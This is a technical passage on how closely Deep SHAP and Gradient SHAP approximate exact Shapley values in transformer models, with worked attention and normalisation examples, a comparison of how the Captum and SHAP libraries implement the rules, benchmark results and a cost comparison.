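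Deep SHAP and Integrated Gradients closely approximate the exact Shapley value when the input is close to the baseline and the network consists of linear layers, smooth activation functions and products handled with the two-player rule. Expanding the scores in powers of the distance from the baseline shows that all three equal the gradient at the midpoint between baseline and input times the token's change, up to terms of third order. In $x_1+x_1^2x_2$ at $(t,t)$, for example, the gap between Integrated Gradients and the exact Shapley value is $t^3/6$, so halving $t$ reduces it to an eighth. This result is of little use for text, where the baseline is a padding token, a zero vector or another sentence, and its embeddings may be far from those of the words it replaces. It also doesn't extend to ReLU networks whose baseline lies on a kink, as the minimum function at $(2t,t)$ shows.

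No one appears to have published a general bound on the error of either method. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for a network's exact Shapley values. It groups coalitions into blocks, bounds the network's output over each block, and combines these bounds using the Shapley weights. Blocks that contain coalitions both with and without a token widen the interval between that token's limits. If every block contained just one coalition and the output bounds were exact, the interval would shrink to the exact value, but that would require enumerating all the coalitions. These limits could be used to check a fast method on one input at a time. The error of a Deep SHAP or Gradient SHAP score is at most its distance from the farther end of the interval and, if the score falls outside the interval, at least its distance from the nearer end.

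## Tests of the propagation rules and software on transformer layers

DeepLIFT's original rules cover weighted sums and functions of one number. Softmax is neither, because the attention weights must sum to 1, so each one depends on all the tokens. The products in attention and the division in normalisation also combine several varying quantities. Deep SHAP needs extra rules for these operations, and software libraries differ in which ones they supply. Gradient SHAP needs no such rules, but it has to average the gradient between baseline and input because the output does not change linearly between them.

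### One attention head

A head with two tokens is small enough to work by hand. Each token supplies an attention score $s_i$, which is the query-key product that enters the softmax, and a value $v_i$, here a single number. The head's output is

$$f=a_1v_1+a_2v_2,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}.$$

The first token has an attention score of $\ln 3$ and a value of 2, and the second has a score of 0 and a value of 1. The baseline is 0 for all four numbers. The attention weights are 1/2 and 1/2 at the baseline and 3/4 and 1/4 at the input. The output is 0 with neither token, 1.5 with only the first, 0.5 with only the second, and 1.75 with both. The exact Shapley values are therefore $(1.5+1.25)/2=1.375$ for the first token and $(0.5+0.25)/2=0.375$ for the second.

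For Gradient SHAP, the first weight at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from baseline to input is $p(\alpha)=3^\alpha/(3^\alpha+1)$. The second token's attention score never moves, so its attribution is its value times its average weight:

$$\int_0^1\bigl(1-p(\alpha)\bigr)\,d\alpha=1-\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3}\approx0.369.$$

By completeness, the first token gets the remaining 1.381. Both numbers are within 0.006 of the exact values. The slope of the output, $\alpha(1+p(\alpha))$, rises from 1.5 at the baseline to 1.96 at the input, so the attributions from a single draw can sum to any value in that range.

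Deep SHAP can treat each product as a two-player game between the attention weight and the value. Each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's baseline and actual values. The first token's value contributes $2\times5/8=1.25$ and the second's contributes $1\times3/8=0.375$. The first weight rises by 1/4 with a multiplier of 1, and the second falls by 1/4 with a multiplier of 1/2, so the weights contribute 0.125 in total. Only the first token's attention score has changed, so that token receives the full 0.125. The totals of 1.375 and 0.375 are the exact Shapley values.

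Some software instead uses the ordinary gradient for the product. If the gradient is evaluated at the input, each factor's multiplier is the other factor's actual value, which counts the joint change in weight and value twice. If it is evaluated at the baseline, the multiplier is the other factor's baseline value, which omits the joint change.

| Method | First token | Second token | Sum (correct: 1.75) |
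|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.375 | 0.375 | 1.75 |
| Gradient SHAP (expected) | 1.381 | 0.369 | 1.75 |
| Deep SHAP, two-player product rule | 1.375 | 0.375 | 1.75 |
| Deep SHAP, ordinary gradient of the product at the input | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Deep SHAP, ordinary gradient of the product at the baseline | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The exact match in the third row depends on the second attention score staying constant. If that score falls from 0 to $-\ln 3$, the exact values become 1.575 and 0.325. Deep SHAP gives 1.5 and 0.4, even with the exact Shapley values of the softmax, and Gradient SHAP gives about 1.549 and 0.351. All three pairs sum to the correct total of 1.9.

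### Normalisation

Normalisation can cause much larger errors. RMS normalisation, a simpler relative of layer normalisation, divides each coordinate by the root mean square of the vector. Suppose a hidden vector has two coordinates, one determined by token A and the other by token B, and both rise from 0 to 1. The first normalised coordinate is

$$y=\frac{x_A}{\sqrt{(x_A^2+x_B^2)/2+\varepsilon}},$$

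where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, here 0.00001. The output is 0 with neither token or only B, about 1.414 with only A, and 1 with both. Token B lowers the output because it makes the divisor larger.

| Method | Token A | Token B | Sum (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.21 | −0.21 | 1 |
| Gradient SHAP (expected) | 3.72 | −2.72 | 1 |
| Deep SHAP, separate rules for square, inverse root and product | 79.8 | −78.8 | 1 |
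| Ordinary gradient at the input | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary gradient at the baseline | 316.2 | 0 | 316.2 |

The third row applies Rescale to the square and to the inverse square root, and the two-player rule to the product of the inverse square root and $x_A$. The inverse square root falls from 316 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The two-player rule multiplies A's coordinate by the average of these two values, about 158.6, and gives the fall a contribution of −157.6, which A and B share equally. These large numbers cancel in the sum, so a completeness check would pass.

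The ordinary gradient at the input fails for a different reason. Stretching a vector hardly changes its normalised version, so the slope at the input along the line from a zero baseline is almost zero. The contributions therefore sum to about 0 for a vector of any length, even though the output differs from the baseline output.

The output reaches 90% of its final value in the first 0.7% of the line from the baseline to the input, so Gradient SHAP needs samples from that short stretch to capture most of the change. With 200 random draws, there is about a 27% chance that none lands there.

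The zero vector at the baseline makes this an extreme case, but it can occur in practice. Llama models use RMS normalisation, rotary position embeddings and no bias terms, so if every token's baseline is a zero embedding, the hidden vectors at the baseline are zero in every layer. Baselines made of real tokens keep the divisor away from zero, which should make the distortion much smaller.

### What Captum does

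Captum's June 2026 source code attaches Deep SHAP's rules to certain modules, the building blocks of PyTorch models. It also applies the rules to certain functions that the model calls directly, by intercepting those calls. All other operations keep their ordinary gradient, evaluated at the input.

| Operation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| ReLU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh | Rescale |
| Softmax as a module | Rescale, separately for each coordinate |
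| Softmax as a function | Separate rules for exponential and division |
| Product or ratio of two varying quantities | Two-player rule |
| Matrix product of two varying matrices | Average of the other matrix's baseline and actual values |
| Layer normalisation as a module or function | Ordinary gradient |
| PyTorch's combined attention function | Ordinary gradient |

Many transformers use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. GELU takes a single input, so the Rescale rule suits it. The combined attention function computes the softmax and both matrix products in one call, so Captum cannot apply its rules to the steps inside. In the two-token example, the ordinary gradient of the whole head gives 1.706 and 0.25, which sum to 1.956.

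Which rule applies therefore depends on how a programmer wrote the model. RMS normalisation has a rule for every nonlinear step if the code uses a square, an inverse square root and a product. Layer normalisation written with an ordinary square root does not, because that function isn't on the list. Captum also has a rule for squares but not for cubes, which matters for GELU when an approximation with a cubic term is written out in the code. Neither SiLU, the activation function in Llama models, nor matrix products written with PyTorch's *einsum* function have a rule.

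Captum does not warn about missing rules. Its only routine warning is that it has attached temporary code to the model's activations. It returns the completeness gap only on request, but it stops with an error if the model reuses an activation module, which can happen when several layers share one.

### What SHAP does

According to its description on PyPI, the Python package index, SHAP uses Shapley equations to linearise softmax, products and divisions, and its PyTorch support is "preliminary". The TensorFlow and PyTorch versions differ in how finely they divide a model.

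The TensorFlow version replaces the gradients of individual operations. An older copy of SHAP's *deep_tf.py* splits softmax into an exponential, a sum and a division, and treats each separately. According to comments in Captum's code, its two-player rule uses the same split as SHAP's. Operations without a rule keep their ordinary gradient. SHAP takes the final multipliers from the baseline's side of the calculation, while Captum takes them from the input's side. For an unsupported product of attention weights and values, SHAP would therefore give 1 and 0.5, and Captum would give 1.75 and 0.25.

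This TensorFlow code can also start from token IDs. It treats the embedding lookup as a component with one input, the ID, and attributes the whole change in the embedding to that ID. The code divides by the difference between two IDs and later multiplies by the same difference, so the arbitrary numbering does not affect the result. The token's attribution equals the sum over embedding coordinates that a user would otherwise compute by hand.

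SHAP's PyTorch version attaches its rules only to modules, so it has no rule for a matrix product or softmax that the model's code calls directly. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list three additions to PyTorch support from version 0.44 (December 2023) to version 0.52 (May 2026): the SELU activation, a layer that passes its input through unchanged, and a layer that only reshapes its input. The notes mention no rule for layer normalisation or attention. The only change SHAP lists for its deep explainer in the version 0.53 release candidate is the removal of outdated TensorFlow warnings.

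Unlike Captum, SHAP checks by default whether the attributions sum to the correct total. In the older TensorFlow code, a difference of 0.01 or more stops the calculation with an error message that lists rounding and unsupported operations as possible causes. The threshold is the same for every output, so the check can miss a large relative error when the output is a small probability. The check also uses the average over all baselines, so positive and negative differences can cancel. Captum reports the difference for each baseline separately.

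A third implementation, *ONNXExplainer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), does not handle the product problem. It rebuilds the method for ONNX, a format for moving networks between software frameworks. It treats matrix multiplication as linear and uses its ordinary gradient. This is correct when one matrix contains fixed weights, as in a standard layer, but not when that matrix contains attention weights that depend on the input. The speed tests used four image networks, which would not reveal the difference.

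### An audit with a missing rule

tangermeme, a library for explaining models of DNA sequences, has published a direct test of what happens when a rule is missing. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* compares its own Deep SHAP code with Captum's on BPNet, a convolutional network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. The network has no attention layers, but one of the explained outputs multiplies numbers by their own softmax probabilities, which is close to what attention does.

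The input was a random sequence of 2,114 DNA letters with a short binding pattern, AGATAAG, in the middle. The background sample was 20 shuffled copies of the input. For a simple output, the predicted number of DNA reads, both libraries had rules for every nonlinear step, and their attributions agreed. The completeness gaps were at most about $2\times10^{-7}$, which is rounding error.

The second output summarised the predicted shape of the binding signal. The model computed it in a custom layer that neither library recognised, so both treated the layer's product as linear. The gaps rose to between 0.66 and 1.40. tangermeme printed a warning, but Captum returned the same faulty attributions without one. After the user registered the layer as nonlinear, tangermeme's gaps fell below $10^{-6}$. Registering it in Captum, which required editing a dictionary inside the library, also brought the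 gaps close to zero.

The faulty attributions looked plausible. For the strong pattern, they highlighted the same letters as the corrected attributions, but with larger values. They also highlighted the letters of a weaker pattern, GATAA, which the corrected attributions did not, and the model's predicted signal for that sequence had no clear peak. A user who judged the faulty attributions by appearance would have concluded that the model detected a binding site there.

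Captum can also report a large gap when the multipliers are correct, because it measures the gap after a further correction that users of DNA models often apply to them. In one such case, it reported gaps of about −2.3 to −3.8 for the first output. Rounding also causes small gaps, which rose to as much as $10^{-4}$ when the calculation moved from a CPU to a GPU and fell to about $10^{-16}$ on both with double precision. tangermeme's rule of thumb is that gaps routinely above 0.01 indicate a missing rule, while rounding usually produces gaps of 0.001 or less.

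The audit used an older version of Captum. The June 2026 code has a rule for products of two varying quantities, so this particular failure should no longer occur. Layer normalisation can still cause the same kind of failure.

### Why a small completeness gap is not enough

Exact Shapley values sum to the change in output, a property called completeness. If the computed attributions miss that sum by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, and the tokens' absolute errors add up to at least the size of the gap. Matching the sum does not prove the attributions correct, because moving credit from one token to another leaves the sum unchanged. In a text of 100 tokens, 99 attributions could take any values and the last could still be set to make the sum match.

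Captum's two softmax rules show how this can happen in working software. The results below come from applying the rules by hand to the attention head, using the two-player rule for the products. The second column repeats the original example. In the third column, the second attention score moves from 0 to 0.001, which barely changes the output.

| Softmax rule | Second attention score stays at 0 | Second attention score moves to 0.001 |
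|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.375 and 0.375 | 1.375 and 0.375 |
| Softmax as a function | 1.250 and 0.375 (gap −0.125) | 1.250 and 0.500 (no gap) |
| Softmax as a module | 1.500 and 0.375 (gap +0.125) | 1.500 and 0.250 (no gap) |

The function version subtracts the largest attention score from all of them before taking exponentials, to avoid overflow. This turns the scores $\ln 3$ and 0 into 0 and $-\ln 3$, while both baseline scores remain 0. The change now appears at the second token, although only the first token's score changed. Captum converts the result back by scaling each score's multiplier by the ratio of the shifted change to the original one. The second score's credit disappears if that score has not changed, but if it has changed even slightly, it gets credit that belongs to the first.

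SHAP's older TensorFlow code makes the same conversion. It subtracts the maximum despite a comment above the conversion that this "might mess up the attributions". SHAP's check would catch the gap of 0.125 in the second column but miss the errors in the third, where each attribution is wrong by 0.125.

The module version treats each attention weight as a function of its own score alone. When a rise in the first token's score lowers the second token's weight, it therefore attributes that fall to the second token.

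Tangermeme's correction has the same limitation. Its rule for the custom layer compares the change in each coordinate's output with the change in that coordinate's input, although the softmax makes every output depend on all the inputs. The gaps vanish because the changes add up correctly, but this doesn't show that each DNA letter has its exact Shapley value.

### Findings from layer-wise relevance propagation

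Research on a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), has tested backward rules directly on transformers. Like Deep SHAP, LRP passes an output back through a network one layer at a time, but it distributes the output itself rather than its change from a baseline. It aims to keep the total constant at every layer, a property called conservation.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of LRP. CP-LRP, introduced in *XAI for Transformers* (Ali and colleagues, 2022), treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the credit through the values. AttnLRP (2024) splits the credit for each product equally between its two factors, then passes the weights' share through the softmax using a linear approximation at the actual attention scores.

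Holding the attention weights constant gives attributions of 1.5 and 0.25 in the two-token example. Each differs from the exact value by 0.125, and their sum is correct only because the values are 0 at the baseline. With other baseline values, Deep SHAP would lose completeness under this rule, because a change in attention would also change how much of those baseline values reaches the output.

You et al. prove that AttnLRP's product rule depends on the order of multiplication. Their proof uses a product of three numbers, the same case that showed earlier that Deep SHAP's two-player rule violates implementation invariance. With a zero baseline, both rules split every product's attribution equally between its two factors, so the result applies directly to Deep SHAP.

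They also tested this on small attention networks without softmax, trained to recognise handwritten digits with about 85% accuracy. Two versions shared the same weights and computed the same function, but one multiplied queries by keys first and the other multiplied keys by values first. AttnLRP's attributions for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated Gradients gave identical attributions for both, as its definition requires.

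The larger experiment used BERT, a transformer text classifier, on two sets of film reviews. It compared each method with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output falls when one token is missing.

| Method | Correlation on SST (short reviews) | Correlation on IMDB (long reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

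Skipping the softmax raised the correlation substantially on SST but hardly at all on IMDB. The gains came mainly from the middle and later layers. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. This conclusion fits the SST results better than the IMDB results.

These correlations are weak evidence about the accuracy of Deep SHAP or Gradient SHAP. A Shapley value averages a token's marginal contributions over different orders of arrival, and a leave-one-out score is only the contribution when the token arrives last. You et al. also remove tokens by masking them from attention, while the baseline game keeps every token in place. In the two-token head, masking the second token gives the first a weight of 1 and raises the output from 1.75 to 2. The second token's leave-one-out score is therefore −0.25, but its Shapley value for the zero baseline is +0.375, so a method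 that reproduced the exact Shapley values would give this token the opposite sign from its leave-one-out score.

The way they normalized the scores may also have affected the results. They divided each text's attributions by their sum, and dividing by a negative sum reverses the sign of every attribution and therefore of the correlation. This could matter for methods with signed attributions, such as Integrated Gradients.

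You and colleagues offer two explanations for the softmax error that only partly apply to Deep SHAP. The first is that AttnLRP gives credit for uniform attention, which the network would produce without any evidence from the text. Deep SHAP subtracts a baseline, so attention scores that are the same in the input and baseline runs get no credit. The second is that a linear approximation at one point misses the large effect of removing a token. Deep SHAP's rules use the whole change from the baseline, but layers with only an ordinary gradient have the same weakness as AttnLRP.

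You et al. suggest treating larger attention blocks as single units, but do not develop a method. For Deep SHAP, this would mean computing the Shapley values of an entire head with its tokens as players. The two-token head has only four coalitions, so its Shapley values could be computed exactly, however the attention scores changed. A head that attends to 100 tokens has $2^{100}$ coalitions, so its Shapley values would have to be approximated.

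## Experiments that measure the error against exact Shapley values

Hand-worked examples show how Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP can go wrong, but not how large their errors are in a trained network. Measuring those errors requires exact Shapley values for the same network, input, output and baseline, or estimates precise enough to replace them. Researchers get these reference values by running the network on every coalition, drawing many samples, or proving bounds on the exact values.

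### Enumeration and long sampling runs

Enumerating every coalition gives Shapley values that are exact up to rounding, but it only works for short inputs. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) used two ready-made transformer tests from shapiq, a software library for Shapley values. In one, DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, rates the sentiment of 14-token excerpts from film reviews, each with $2^{14}=16{,}384$ coalitions. In the other, a vision transformer classifies photographs, and the players are 16 patches in a 4×4 grid, which gives 65,536 coalitions. Both tests replace absent players with baseline values.

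If one model run takes a millisecond, enumerating every subset of a 14-token excerpt against one baseline takes 16 seconds. Twenty tokens take 17 minutes, and 25 take over nine hours. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) stopped enumerating at 25 players. For larger problems, they used models such as decision trees, whose structure lets exact values be computed quickly.

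Sampling has no such limit on length. Permutation sampling is unbiased, so its average over enough random orders can serve as the reference, but the remaining noise counts against the method under test. If $\hat\phi_i$ is a fixed score, $\phi_i$ the exact value and $\phi_i^{\text{ref}}$ an independent average over $M$ random orders, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i^{\text{ref}})^2\bigr]=(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{M},$$

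where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the token's marginal contribution across orders. A noisy reference therefore makes a good method look worse than it is.

For short texts, sampling to high precision can take more model runs than enumeration. In Fumagalli and colleagues' results on the DistilBERT excerpts, permutation sampling had a typical error of 0.025 with 1,440 model runs, or about 96 orders. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so reducing it to 0.001 would take roughly 60,000 orders and 890,000 runs. Enumeration needs 16,384 runs and has no sampling error.

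### Provable limits

*Verified SHAP* extends exact computation to somewhat larger inputs by bounding the output over whole blocks of coalitions. A block fixes $r$ tokens as present and $q$ tokens as absent and leaves the others free. Its total weight in the Shapley value of token $i$ is

$$\frac{r!\,q!}{(r+q+1)!},$$

which is the probability that, in a random order, the $r$ tokens all come before $i$ and the $q$ tokens all come after it. The algorithm uses these weights to combine the limits from all the blocks, then splits the blocks that leave the most uncertainty.

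For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(2,1)$ with a zero baseline, the first token contributes 0 if the second is absent and 1 if it is present. With a single block, its Shapley value is only known to be between 0 and 1. Splitting on the second token gives two blocks, each with a weight of 1/2 and a known contribution, so the value is exactly 1/2. Deep SHAP with Rescale gives the first token 0, so its error is only known to be at most 1 before the split, but is known to be exactly 1/2 after it.

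The experiments used small networks trained on tabular data, with ten test cases explained per network and a background sample of 100 baselines. The table gives median times on a 48 GB GPU. "Within 10%" means that the exact value differs from the midpoint of the interval by at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Verified SHAP, exact |
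|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Auto | 25 | out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | 49 s | not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | out of memory | 269 s | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached |

The limits for the larger datasets are less informative than they may seem. With 60 features and a baseline output near zero, the average score is about 1.7% of the output, so an interval that extends 10% to either side can be much wider than a typical score. A longer run on one Sonar case reduced the 10% to 1.13%. Such intervals can reveal a large error in a fast method, but they are too wide to rank two methods with errors of one or two per cent.

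The difficulty depends on more than the number of features. The algorithm failed to find tight limits for three datasets with 28, 56 and 58 features, but it took 34 seconds to find exact values for an MNIST digit divided into 64 patches. The calculation finished despite the image's $2^{64}$ coalitions because the bounds showed that the output was constant over many of them. The activation function also affects the running time. On the mushroom data, exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network, 70 seconds with Swish (also known as SiLU), and 670 seconds with tanh.

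None of these networks has attention layers. The main mushroom network has one hidden layer of eight units, and the Sonar network has two layers of 32. A transformer would also require tight bounds for softmax, products of varying quantities and normalisation, so enumeration is a more practical way to get reference values for short texts.

### Ways to score the error

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* uses two measures. The root mean squared error is

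$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2},$$

in the units of the model's output. The other is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores and is 1 if the two orders agree completely. Thies and colleagues instead divide the sum of squared errors by the sum of squared exact values. This relative error doesn't depend on the scale of the output, and it has a natural reference point: a method that gives every token zero has a relative error of exactly 1.

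Rank correlation and relative squared error can disagree sharply. In the RMS normalisation example, the exact values were 1.21 and −0.21, and Gradient SHAP's expected scores were 3.72 and −2.72. The rank correlation is 1, since both methods put token A first, but the relative squared error is about 8, compared with 1 for scoring both tokens zero. Gradient SHAP's scores therefore correctly show which token mattered more but greatly overstate how much each one mattered.

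Inputs that equal their baseline also lower the RMSE. They score zero under exact Shapley values, Deep SHAP and noise-free Gradient SHAP, so they add no error but still count in $n$. A typical MNIST digit has about 150 non-black pixels out of 784. If the baseline is black, the RMSE over all pixels is less than half the RMSE over the non-black pixels. Padding has the same effect in text, so a test on padded texts should exclude the padding tokens.

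### The 2019 comparison

Ancona and colleagues compared fast attribution methods with Shapley values on three trained networks, using a zero baseline throughout. They did not test Deep SHAP separately because, with a fixed zero baseline, it is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. The Rescale results therefore also apply to Deep SHAP with that baseline. Similarly, the Integrated Gradients results apply to Gradient SHAP with one baseline and enough draws to remove the sampling noise.

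They also tested DeepLIFT with RevealCancel, occlusion, permutation sampling, Kernel SHAP and their own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). Occlusion sets one input at a time to zero and records how much the output falls.

An input's Shapley value can be computed by averaging its contribution over all coalitions of each size $k$ from 0 to $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, and then taking the mean of these $n$ averages. DASP estimates each average without sampling coalitions. It treats the weighted sum in each first-layer unit, over a random coalition of size $k$, as normally distributed, with a known mean and variance. It then passes means and variances through the network, once with the input present and once without it, and subtracts the second expected output from the first. The number of network evaluations grows with the square of the number of inputs, or more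 slowly if the user evaluates only some coalition sizes. The normal approximation introduces an error that more computation does not remove.

| Task | Network | Players | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | fully connected | 18 features | exact, 262,144 runs for each of 100 cases |
| Patterns in DNA | two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | 200 letters | about 800,000 sampling iterations for each of 50 sequences |
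| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 784 pixels | sampling on 50 images, about 6 million evaluations in four hours |

The first task is to predict a clinical severity score from a patient's age, sex and 16 measurements of the voice. It is the only one of the three with exact Shapley values for comparison. DASP came closer to these values than the other biased methods, including Rescale and Integrated Gradients, even when it used only a few coalition sizes. Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP became more accurate than DASP, but only with many more model runs.

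On DNA, the best backpropagation method was a mixture of the two DeepLIFT rules, with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, though DASP and the sampling methods did better. Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended this mixture because it highlighted the planted patterns most reliably. The 2019 experiment is stronger evidence for the choice of rule because it measured closeness to Shapley values directly. It also counts against the usual form of Deep SHAP, which applies Rescale in every layer.

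On MNIST, there was again a wide gap between DASP and the other biased methods. The backpropagation methods gave noisier maps of pixel scores, which Ancona and colleagues suggest is because these methods respond more to local gradients. Kernel SHAP did worse than plain permutation sampling, which they suspect was due to its linear model. That explanation is doubtful, because the linear fit returns the exact Shapley values when it includes all coalitions, however nonlinear the network is. It seems more likely that too few coalitions were sampled for a regression with 784 coefficients.

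The study concluded that backpropagation methods are "fast but coarse" approximators of Shapley values. This is direct evidence against treating Deep SHAP or Gradient SHAP scores as exact, even in small networks. The researchers were proposing a competing method, but the reference values do not depend on it, and the Parkinson's values are exact.

How far the result applies to language models is less certain, partly because none of the three networks has attention. The tests also don't include inputs for which treating a token as a whole differs from treating its embedding coordinates separately. Each medical feature or pixel is a single number. DNA networks usually encode a letter as four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so only one differs from a zero baseline, and the letter and its coordinates define the same game. A word embedding, by contrast, has hundreds of coordinates that change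 together. The study also used a zero baseline and did not measure errors averaged over a background sample, which could partly cancel if they have opposite signs for different baselines.

### Enumerated values for transformers

The shapiq tests provide exact Shapley values for transformers, which the 2019 study lacked. Fumagalli and colleagues used these values to compare black-box estimators, which use only the model's outputs for chosen coalitions. The comparison includes neither Deep SHAP nor any gradient method, so it measures only how well the alternatives perform.

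Each test used 30 randomly chosen inputs and about 100 model runs per player. The table shows the root mean squared error, in units of the model's output.

| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 tokens, 1,440 runs | Vision transformer, 16 patches, 1,705 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.0088 | 0.0059 |
| Tree proxy alone | 0.019 | 0.0068 |
| Tree proxy with correction (RegressionMSR) | 0.0056 | 0.0032 |
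| OddSHAP | 0.0068 | 0.0036 |

LeverageSHAP, a version of Kernel SHAP that samples all coalition sizes equally often, had about a third of the error of permutation sampling on the text and about half on the images. *Verified SHAP* also reports lower errors for LeverageSHAP than for Kernel SHAP, measured against exact values for small networks on tabular data. That comparison, too, leaves out Deep SHAP, although the paper lists it among the existing estimators.

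Fumagalli and colleagues' method, OddSHAP, had the best average rank over eight tests, but the corrected tree proxy had a lower mean error on both transformers. The difference is small compared with the variation between excerpts. On DistilBERT, the median squared error was $3.8\times10^{-5}$ for OddSHAP and $2.2\times10^{-5}$ for the corrected proxy, and the proxy's errors on the middle half of excerpts ranged from $1.4\times10^{-5}$ to $4.1\times10^{-5}$.

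One estimator in the comparison assumes that inputs interact only in groups of four or fewer. It did very well on several tree models, but its root mean squared error on DistilBERT was 0.04, worse than that of permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that interactions among five or more inputs still affect the output of deep networks, and they support this with a separate estimate of the strength of interactions of each order. Deep SHAP's pairwise rules can divide such joint effects wrongly, as the product of eight tokens showed.

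Testing Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP on the same excerpts would take little extra computation. Most of the computation is in the enumeration, which takes 491,520 model runs for 30 excerpts. With a single baseline, Deep SHAP would add two forward passes and one backward pass per excerpt, and Gradient SHAP would add 200 of each. The test would also need DistilBERT code that uses only nonlinear operations the software has rules for. Otherwise the measured error would include errors from missing rules as well as from the method's approximation.

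For longer transformer inputs, researchers often use a different test. Thies and colleagues also explained CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, with about 60 to 72 image patches and text tokens as players. Exact values were unavailable, so they measured how CLIP's score changed as they inserted or deleted the players with the highest attributions. This test shows whether a ranking is useful for changing the output, but it doesn't measure how far the attributions are from the exact values.

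### How the newer estimators save runs

OddSHAP relies on a symmetry in the Shapley formula. Write $S^c$ for the tokens outside a coalition $S$. The formula gives $v(S)$ and $v(S^c)$ weights of equal size and opposite sign, so pairing them gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S^c)\bigr].$$

The score is thus a weighted average of the output difference $v(S)-v(S^c)$ over the coalitions $S$ that contain the token, where $S^c$ is the set of tokens not in $S$. Any part of the payoff that is the same for $S$ and $S^c$ has no effect on any score. For the minimum function at $(2,1)$ with a zero baseline, the first token's differences are $v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})=0$ and $v(\{1,2\})-v(\varnothing)=1$. Each has a weight of 1/2, so their average is 1/2, the exact Shapley value.

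This explains why Kernel SHAP converges faster when it samples each coalition together with its complement. The pairs separate the part of the payoff that affects the Shapley values from the part that cancels. OddSHAP fits only the part that affects them.

1. Sample coalitions in complementary pairs and run the model on them.
2. Fit an ensemble of decision trees that predicts the output from which tokens are present.
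3. Use the trees to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of tokens, since the effects of even-sized groups cancel.
4. Fit a regression with one term for each token and each chosen interaction, and compute the Shapley values of the fitted function.

With default settings, the regression has one term for every ten model runs. For 14 tokens and 1,440 runs, it has 144 terms, of which 14 are for single tokens and 130 are for interactions. Odd-sized groups of three or more tokens give 8,178 possible interactions, so the method depends on the trees to pick the important ones. If there are fewer than ten runs per token, the method returns the Shapley values of the trees.

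The corrected tree proxy makes heavier use of the trees. It splits the payoff into the trees' prediction $\hat v$ and the remainder, and uses the fact that Shapley values add up across games:

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(\hat v)+\phi_i(v-\hat v).$$

The first term can be computed exactly and quickly. A coalition reaches a leaf of a tree if it contains a certain set of $r$ tokens and none of another set of $\ell$ tokens, and the leaf then predicts some value $c$. If tokens are added in random order, a required token completes the conditions for that leaf with probability $(r-1)!\,\ell!/(r+\ell)!$, so its score is $c$ times that probability. A forbidden token breaks the conditions with probability $r!\,(\ell-1)!/(r+\ell)!$, so its score is $-c$ times that probability. Summing each token's scores over all the leaves gives the Shapley values of the ensemble.

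The estimator computes the second term by sampling the remainder on the same coalitions used to fit the trees. If the trees predict well, the remainder and its sampling noise are both small. On DistilBERT, this correction reduced the tree proxy's mean squared error by a factor of about 12. Thies and colleagues found that the correction consistently improves estimates of single-player scores but can worsen estimates of interactions among larger groups.

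Both estimators are guaranteed to approach the exact Shapley values as the number of runs approaches the number of coalitions, but Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP are not.

### Cost

Comparing methods by model passes is fairer than comparing them by seconds, because running time also depends on code quality. If the network's weights stay fixed, a backward pass to the embeddings takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the table counts each as one pass. It assumes 200 draws for Gradient SHAP and 100 coalitions per token for estimators that use only the model's outputs.

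| Method | Passes for $n$ tokens and $K$ baselines | 14 tokens, 1 baseline | 14 tokens, 100 baselines | 100 tokens, 100 baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | $2K+1$ | 3 | 201 | 201 |
| Gradient SHAP | $400$ | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Kernel SHAP, LeverageSHAP, OddSHAP, tree proxy | $100nK$ | 1,400 | 140,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Enumeration | $2^nK$ | 16,384 | 1,638,400 | about $1.3\times10^{32}$ |

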